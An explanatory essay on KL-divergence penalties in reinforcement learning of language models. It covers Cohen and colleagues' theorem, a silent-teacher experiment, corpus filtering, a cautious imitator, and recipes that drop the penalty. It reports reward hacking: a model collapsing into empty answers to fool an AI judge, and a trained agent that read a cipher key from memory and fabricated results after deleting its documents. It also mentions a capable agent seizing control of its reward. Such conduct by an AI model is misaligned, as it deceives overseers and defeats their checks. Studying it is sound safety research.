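More data does little to help the imitator. It makes simple events less likely to be new, so the optimized model may have to wait for a new event that takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof relies on the passage of time, since the trillionth step of an agent's life is new however much has happened before, and takes very little code to recognize. They compare this to self-driving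 cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The paper doesn't conclude that KL divergence is the wrong measure, because it becomes infinite if the optimizer gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy. The paper shows that total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. It penalizes moving 1 percent of probability to an impossible action the same as moving it to an ordinary one, so the optimizer moves probability only to the actions with the highest expected reward, even when the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

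The theorem depends on strong idealizations, since no computer can run Solomonoff induction and the optimized model is allowed an unlimited search for good plans. The theorem also doesn't prove that earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful. Cohen and colleagues take that claim from other work, which argues that a sufficiently capable agent could permanently secure its reward by taking control of the reward away from people.

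The 20-bit figure is also only an illustration. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of the addition small, but it has to include a search procedure and Bayes' rule. If the whole addition took 300 bits, the limit would be 208 nats, far above the budgets in their experiment. That would still be very little for an agent that acts for years, but the limit would be almost useless for judging a single chat.

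The experiment supports only part of the theoretical argument. Mixtral gave some probability to a simple behavior, silence, that a real teacher would hardly ever show, and the optimized teacher exploited it. But silence is simple in itself, while the behavior in the theorem is simple because a short program can define it as whatever earns the most reward. The teacher also began switching to silence at the start of the chat rather than after a new event. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly.

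### Two explanations for the cheap silence

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data, the rate that corresponds to 10 nats, includes a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teachers are within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the training data. The difference would be prediction error, with Mixtral assigning silence a higher probability than its frequency in the training data.

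Their doubt is reasonable if the corpus contains only conversations that took place. But composition mismatch would give the same result if the corpus contained enough transcripts with empty turns. A language worksheet might print "Teacher:" and "Student:" with blank lines for students to fill in. A crawler might keep the speakers' names and lose their messages, or a chat program might export only the speaker's label for each picture it left out. These empty turns don't record anyone staying silent, but an accurate model of this text would still predict more of them after the first few.

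Under either explanation, the first empty turns would be improbable and the later ones probable, so this pattern can't settle the question. Both explanations could also be partly right. For example, blank forms might explain why Mixtral continues a silence so readily, while prediction error explains why it starts one as often as it does.

If blank transcripts are responsible, developers can remove them from the corpus, although the logarithm limits how much this helps. If prediction error is responsible, filtering won't help, and developers need a reference policy that is better at ruling things out, such as the cautious imitator that Cohen and colleagues propose.

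### A corpus search that could tell them apart

Mistral hasn't published Mixtral's training data, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a model whose corpus is public, such as OLMo. They would measure how many nats a teacher needs to make the chat go silent and stay silent. They could then search the corpus for dialogues that also go silent and stay that way.

The tools for such a search exist. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced an engine that searches for word sequences of any length in a trillion tokens of text, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) extends exact search to collections on the scale of the internet. Researchers could look for empty turns, where one speaker's label is followed immediately by another's. They should try many pairs of labels, such as "Interviewer" and "Guest" or "Agent" and "Customer", because a model can apply what it learns about empty turns in one kind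 of dialogue to another. They would also need to count all the dialogues with those labels, including those without empty turns, and weight each document by how often the developers used it in training.

Suppose an optimizer incurs a penalty of 10 nats under the OLMo teacher for going silent. If one in 2,000 comparable dialogues in the corpus goes silent, an optimizer could copy them for a penalty of at most 7.6 nats, even under a perfect model of the corpus. Composition mismatch would then be enough to explain why the penalty is so low. If only one in 10 million does, the penalty under a perfect model would be about 16 nats, and OLMo would be giving silence about 450 times too much probability, which would be strong evidence for prediction error.

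Finding no silent dialogues would be informative only if the sample were large enough. If researchers checked 10,000 dialogues and found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, well above one in 22,000. They would have to check about 66,000 dialogues without finding one to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 22,000.

They would also have to decide which dialogues count as comparable. A blank worksheet may be a poor match for a chat in which a student has already spoken. They could take the first few turns of real dialogues from the corpus and compare how often the next turn is empty with the probability OLMo gives to an empty turn. Repeating this after one, two and three empty turns would show whether OLMo overestimates the chance that a silence starts, the chance that it continues, or both.

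A test that takes more compute would be to remove the blank dialogues from the training data and train a new model. If the new model gave silence a much lower probability, the blank dialogues were an important cause of the original probability. If the probability hardly changed, it probably had some other cause.

### What the penalty still prevents

The KL penalty discourages many separate oddities much more strongly than one odd decision followed by ordinary text. Suppose a model always produces the same 50 garbled tokens, and the reference policy gives each one a probability of one in a million. The penalty is then about 690 nats, because no process in the corpus makes that particular garble likely and so every token adds to the total. A polite paragraph that misleads a customer about a refund may add only a few nats, because almost every word in it is likely under the reference policy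 once the paragraph has begun.

Even conspicuous changes in a model's behavior can occur despite a KL penalty if they earn enough reward. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run with such a penalty in which the model collapsed into giving nearly empty answers because an AI judge kept accepting them.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter questioned whether imitation is fundamentally a weaker guide than reward in new situations. The commenter argued that if a model can work out what would earn reward in an unfamiliar situation, it can probably work out what normal behavior would be there too. Another replied that reward applies to more situations than behavior does, because people can recognize that a chess game was won or that malaria was cured even when they would never have taken the steps that led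 there.

The reply seems right about tasks with a clear result, which are also where developers most want a model to do better than people. The first commenter's point is stronger for customer service, where a sensible model has plenty of evidence that agents would handle a ten-digit order number in the usual way. Under the theorem, such a model would give the usual behavior most of the weight, but the penalty depends on how little weight it leaves for everything else.

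A third commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. The commenter suggested checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from individual tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. This check would easily catch the silent teacher, since "the teacher never speaks" is an odd summary of a lesson. It may not help in general, because a summary of a well-planned deception might look ordinary.

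### Nonhuman behavior and harmful behavior

Much nonhuman behavior is harmless. A tracking program that prints the time of every scan does something no person would do by hand, and customers are glad to have it. But people write threats, run frauds and describe murders, and a corpus contains many examples of all three. The ln(1/w) limit applies to these processes as well. If human swindlers have a weight of 0.1 percent after a prompt about refunds, an optimized model can copy them while diverging from the pretrained model by at most 6.9 nats, and its behavior would still be close to human behavior.

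A reference policy that modeled people perfectly would still permit harmful behavior unless those people would never engage in it, which is why Cohen and colleagues' argument starts from trusted people. Nonhuman text makes the problem worse mainly by allowing behavior that a perfect model of people would rule out, such as continuing forever without getting tired or embarrassed.

The limit also applies only to how much optimization it takes to reach a behavior, and optimization does not favor behavior that earns no extra reward. A developer with an accurate reward therefore has much less to fear from a nonhuman process that is easy to reach.

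How well the penalty protects against an inaccurate reward depends partly on how common huge errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when such errors are extremely rare (light-tailed), the best policies can become arbitrarily useful as the penalty is relaxed. If huge errors are more common (heavy-tailed), however, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

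For example, suppose the reference policy produces a particular meaningless reply once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives that reply a score of a million. An optimized model that uses the reply once in a thousand times raises its average reward by 1,000, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013 nats. The other 999 in every thousand replies can stay the same, so customers get no benefit from the higher reward.

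Kwa and colleagues measured reward models whose errors appeared to be light-tailed, though they warn that the errors in future sources of reward may not be. A reward can also favor nonhuman behavior without extreme errors. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, no reply could score more than 1, and silence earned a higher total by scoring 0.5 many times.

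## Whether a better reference policy can be built

Developers could fix the problem by changing the corpus if Mixtral predicts silent teachers because it was trained on blank transcripts. But if Mixtral overestimated how often silence occurs in its corpus, cleaner data wouldn't help, and developers would need a better way to train on the existing text. Most proposed remedies address only one of these problems. Many developers of reasoning models have stopped using the penalty for diverging from a reference policy.

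### Filtering for human authorship

Removing text that no person wrote would reduce composition mismatch, but the filters developers use mostly check a page's form, such as its length, punctuation and repetition. They can therefore remove text written by people and keep text generated by programs.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering removes text that some website owners serve to AI companies' crawlers in protest. Some of this text is endless generated nonsense meant to waste a crawler's time, and some is fluent prose and code with deliberate errors. The researchers ran samples through reproductions of four public filtering pipelines, one for code and three for prose. The code pipeline kept 93.6 percent of the misleading code, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub, though about two-thirds of the misleading files they checked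 by hand had defects. The prose pipelines kept between 0.1 and 50.8 percent of the misleading prose. They kept at most 6.7 percent of the nonsense from two well-known tools, but two of the three kept about two-thirds of the pages from a homemade tool.

Even when the pipelines removed misleading prose, they did so for reasons other than its errors. Much of the misleading prose looked like technical documentation, and the rule that caught most of it removed genuine documentation even more often. One quality classifier scored 42.6 percent of the misleading prose high enough to keep, but only 11.2 percent of genuine English pages from a raw crawl.

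Very little of this text seems to have reached a finished corpus so far. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus, for the output of a single site and found one page. The crawls behind those documents had captured only 36 of the site's pages, so the low count reflects how rare this text was in 2025 more than how well FineWeb's filters work.

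AI detectors estimate authorship more directly. If language models wrote 10 percent of a corpus, and a detector flags 90 percent of their pages and 1 percent of human ones, removing every flagged page cuts the machine-written share to 1.1 percent. That is a large improvement for a pollster who reads the model's probabilities as shares of people, but it only raises an optimizer's maximum penalty for copying those language models from 2.3 to 4.5 nats.

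Developers also have reasons to put machine-written text back. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes strictly filtering math and science pages to exclude synthetic, AI-generated and template-based text, then adding synthetic long documents and synthetic records of AI agents at work in a later stage. This makes sense for building a capable model, but it makes the resulting checkpoint a worse model of what people write.

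Filtering also removes human-written text, as C4's list of banned words did, and it can't correct prediction error. It may even increase that error, because the model has less text to learn from.

### Provenance records and older text

Provenance records document where a text came from and how it was produced, so developers who have them don't need to guess authorship from style. Zhang and colleagues traced the page in FineWeb to its source because the page's timestamp matched the web archive's record to the second. They recommend that developers check either the provenance of their sources or the correctness of the content, since surface quality is a poor guide to both.

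An online shop could keep similar records of whether an agent typed a reply, picked it from a library or sent an AI assistant's draft. A developer could then model how agents write by training only on the typed replies. But such records have to be made when the text is written, and most of the web has none. Few of the pages in the Pew Research Center's sample even had a publication date in their code. People who sell human-written text would also have a motive to label other text as human-written.

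A cheaper substitute is to use only text that a crawler archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crawl date is more reliable than the date on the page, because the owner may have rewritten the page after that date. Developers would also have to change how they remove duplicates. Olmo 3's pipeline kept the most recent version of near-identical pages, the one most likely to include a language model's edits.

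Text from before late 2022 still contains spam, automatic notices, generated code and machine translations. C4's machine-translated patents and phone lookup pages are all older than that, as are the translated sentences that Thompson and colleagues studied. A cutoff at that date would mostly remove fluent chatbot text. It would therefore complement a prompt, which easily excludes a tracking log but is less reliable at excluding a good imitation of a customer. Some imitations would remain, because scripted chatbots and stock replies are older than ChatGPT.

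The main drawback of a date cutoff is that the model would have no information about events, products or slang since 2022, and this gap widens every year. The cutoff also doesn't reduce reporting bias, because people were just as selective about what they published before then.

### Fine-tuning on demonstrations

Developers can instead pay people to do the task and fine-tune the reference policy on what they write. If 500 customer service agents answer complaints about late parcels and the model trains on their replies, spam and help pages lose most of their influence on its predicted replies to such complaints. This reduces composition mismatch more directly than filtering does, because the developers choose who writes the replies.

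The method fits easily into existing practice, because the reference policy is usually already a fine-tuned model. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, language models usually give every token some probability, so the penalty discourages unlikely responses but doesn't rule them out.

Some prediction error therefore remains after fine-tuning. Suppose that none of 10,000 demonstrated conversations goes silent, but the fine-tuned model gives silence a probability of one in 10,000. Lowering that to one in a million would reduce the average log loss by only about 0.0001 nats per conversation, so training does almost nothing to correct it. But when the model is used as the reference policy, the same change would raise the KL penalty for always going silent from 9.2 to 13.8 nats. Even Centaur, which was trained on millions of human choices, didn't act like a person over a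 whole session.

The benefit also depends on whether people or language models wrote the demonstrations. Language models wrote many of the examples used to fine-tune GLM-5. For logic problems, its developers used rejection sampling, generating many answers and keeping those that passed a check. A penalty for departing from a reference policy trained on such data keeps the optimized model close to another language model. In a later stage, the developers added responses by human experts because training on model-written responses alone tended to produce verbose, formulaic text.

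Human demonstrations are expensive, and they cover only what people can do. People can demonstrate a good apology, for example, but not the solution to a problem that no one has solved.

### An imitator that uses the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proposed a cautious imitator that addresses prediction error. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight that depends on how well the model has predicted the demonstrator so far. At each step it ignores any model whose weight is less than a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives:

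P(action | cautious imitator) = minimum over plausible models m of P(action | m)

Suppose three equally plausible models predict what an agent will do about a late parcel.

| Next step | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the order number | 70% | 60% | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| Offer a refund | 30% | 39% | 35% | 34.7% | 30% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |

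An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses average probabilities, so an optimized model could always say nothing for a penalty of 5.7 nats. The cautious imitator uses minimum probabilities and gives saying nothing a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite. The minimum probabilities add up to only 90 percent, and the remaining 10 percent is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

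Cohen and colleagues use this imitator as a reference policy in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. Suppose that the true model of the demonstrator is one of the plausible models. A minimum can't exceed any of the values it covers, so the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Lowering the reference policy's probabilities can only raise the KL divergence, so

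KL(optimized || demonstrator) ≤ KL(optimized || cautious imitator)

An optimized model that stays within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. This is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator, because an optimized model can match the imitator exactly and still do things the demonstrator never does.

Taking the minimum also guards against programs that imitate an agent until a ten-digit order number appears and then maximize reward. Such a program can lower an action's probability but can't raise it. If it is still on the list when the number appears, its predictions will differ from the true model's, and the imitator will become more likely to ask for help.

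The guarantee fails if the imitator drops the true model from its list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9 percent.

### Asking for help

An optimized model needs some way to decline to act, because it can't otherwise match the reference policy's probabilities when they add up to less than 1. If it had to act every time, a step like the one in the table would use at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, and about 95 such steps would exhaust a budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the model to stop, and would ideally have a person make the decision instead.

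Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tried their imitator on a toy problem in which it recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. A client quits once it becomes clear that the recommendations don't match their tastes. Over 32,768 steps the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Clients needed recommendations on about three-eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked for help on about 4 percent of those.

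They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, but the guarantee is very weak. With the values of w and α above, the imitator could ask for help at every step for more than 10^34 steps and still satisfy it.

Nobody has a practical version for language models. The toy problem had about half a million possible demonstrators, all simple enough for a program to track, whereas pretraining produces a single network with no weighted list of alternatives. One could train several networks and take the minimum of their probabilities. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, however, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same text could easily share an error. If they all gave silence a probability of 0.01 percent, the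 minimum would also be 0.01 percent. The proof also assumes that one model on the list describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person.

The cautious imitator protects people only if its training data come from people they trust. If it learned from a web corpus, the "demonstrator" in the inequality would be everything that produced the corpus, including spam programs and the sources of blank worksheets. The imitator would be meant to reproduce even a program with a weight of 0.01 percent, and the guarantee would not stop an optimizer from copying that program at a KL divergence of 9.2 nats. Developers would therefore need demonstrations from known people as well as a better way of learning from them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty of this kind could limit how far a model surpasses people.

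### Training without the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that developers of all cutting-edge language models used a KL penalty. Most published recipes for reasoning models have since dropped it. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty as unnecessary because a model can move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. *MiMo* (2025) reports that removing it did not make training less stable. Ettinger and colleagues found the same for Olmo 3 and called removal a common practice. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (May 2026) says that recent large open systems have converged on omitting it. Lambert writes that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference policy.

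One reason is that the source of the reward has changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical when the reward comes from a learned model, because the model being trained may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. For many reasoning tasks, a program can check the answer instead. In *DAPO*, an answer earns 1 if it matches the correct one and −1 if it doesn't. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that with such rewards, the penalty may be unnecessary and may restrict learning too much.

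Developers also remove the penalty for practical reasons. GLM-5's developers did so to make reinforcement learning faster. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) explains that the two graphics processors used for training didn't have enough memory for both the model and its reference policy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already raised doubts about what the penalty adds. The researchers trained models against one reward model and graded them with another, which stood in for people's true preferences. A model's grade depended only on how far it had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. A larger penalty just stopped the movement sooner, much as ending the run early would. The researchers saw some evidence that this result depends on the training settings.

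Some developers still find the penalty useful. *GrowMTP* (2026), which covers math and coding, keeps it with a β of 0.01 and the initial checkpoint as the reference policy. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training without it easily collapsed, and a β of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent that. *APO* (2025) reports that without the penalty, a model's reasoning improved faster at first but later got worse, and the model scored lower on general tests throughout. All these recipes come from published research, mostly on open models, so they are weak evidence about how companies train the strongest closed models.

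### What constrains a model without a KL penalty

Most of these recipes clip their updates. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set ratio since the model generated the text, training stops pushing it higher. GLM-5's upper limit is 1.28. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that clipping restrains each update but doesn't limit the total change. A token could become a million times as likely after 56 updates, even if no single update raised its probability by more than a factor of 1.28.

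Another safeguard deals with mismatches between the program that generates text and the program that trains on it. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token because of rounding or because one runs a slightly older copy of the model. GLM-5's training ignores any token whose two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. According to Lambert, when agents use tools over many turns, this kind of drift now causes more trouble than drift from the starting model. The safeguard keeps the model close to a recent version of itself, whether or not that version is humanlike.

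The last stage of GLM-5's training also resembles a KL penalty. To recover skills the model lost in earlier stages, its developers train it to match its own earlier checkpoints, using the difference between its log probabilities and theirs. Those checkpoints have already been through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so this restores skills rather than human behavior.

Without a penalty, training depends heavily on whether the reward is accurate. *Tmax* (2026) trained agents that work by typing commands into a computer, with β set to zero. Lambert, who worked on the project, says that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The researchers generated 14,601 tasks, each with a program to check the result, and had GPT-5.6 Sol review them. It rated 76.4 percent of the checking programs too weak, so an agent could pass without finishing the task, and flagged another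 10.9 percent of tasks for giving away the answer. It found only 7.7 percent free of problems.

The researchers kept the tasks that had no problem, used the same model to repair most of the others, and discarded the remaining 1,036. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on the repaired set raised its score on one benchmark from 49.4 to 65.6 percent, while training on the original set raised it to 59.8 percent. A light check of the trained model still found two clear cases of reward hacking. In one, the model was supposed to break a cipher but read the secret key from the program's memory, after calling this cheating. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholders with the same names, and made up the results. Both attempts scored zero because the benchmark's checks caught them.

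### Whether the base model still matters

The shift away from the penalty makes the debate about base models less important for reinforcement learning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when β is zero, the objective depends only on the expected reward, not on the base model. If an automatic notice earns 1 and every other reply earns 0, the best policy is to send the notice every time, whether the base model sent it once in ten replies or once in a billion. Even a reference policy that imitated people perfectly would change nothing, so developers who want human-like behavior would have to put it into the reward. The debate remains just as important for a pollster who uses a base model's probabilities directly.

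But the base model still affects what a model can learn in training, because the model learns only from what it generates. In *Tmax*, the agent made 32 attempts at each task, and the training program discarded any task on which every attempt earned the same reward. The 9-billion-parameter model solved roughly 60 percent of the tasks at least once and learned nothing from the tasks it always failed.

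The number of attempts therefore works a little like a limit on KL divergence. A run of 500 steps, with eight tasks per step and 32 attempts per task, uses 128,000 attempts. If the starting model shows some behavior once in 22,000 attempts (10 nats), the behavior should appear about six times and could then grow if it receives more reward. A behavior that appears once in a billion attempts will almost certainly never occur. The weight of a nonhuman process in the base model affects whether its behavior ever appears during training, even with no penalty for departing from the base model.

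Lambert also cites research showing that, among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find ones close to the starting model in KL divergence. The researchers attribute this to training on the model's own output. This tendency helps explain why models can keep most of their earlier skills without a KL penalty, and it gives developers a reason to care what the starting model is like.

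That tendency is much weaker protection than a fixed budget, because training can reach a very unlikely behavior in stages. A teacher that would almost never go silent might first learn to give shorter replies, because more of them fit into an episode. Once short replies are common, very short ones appear often enough to earn reward, and eventually so do empty ones.
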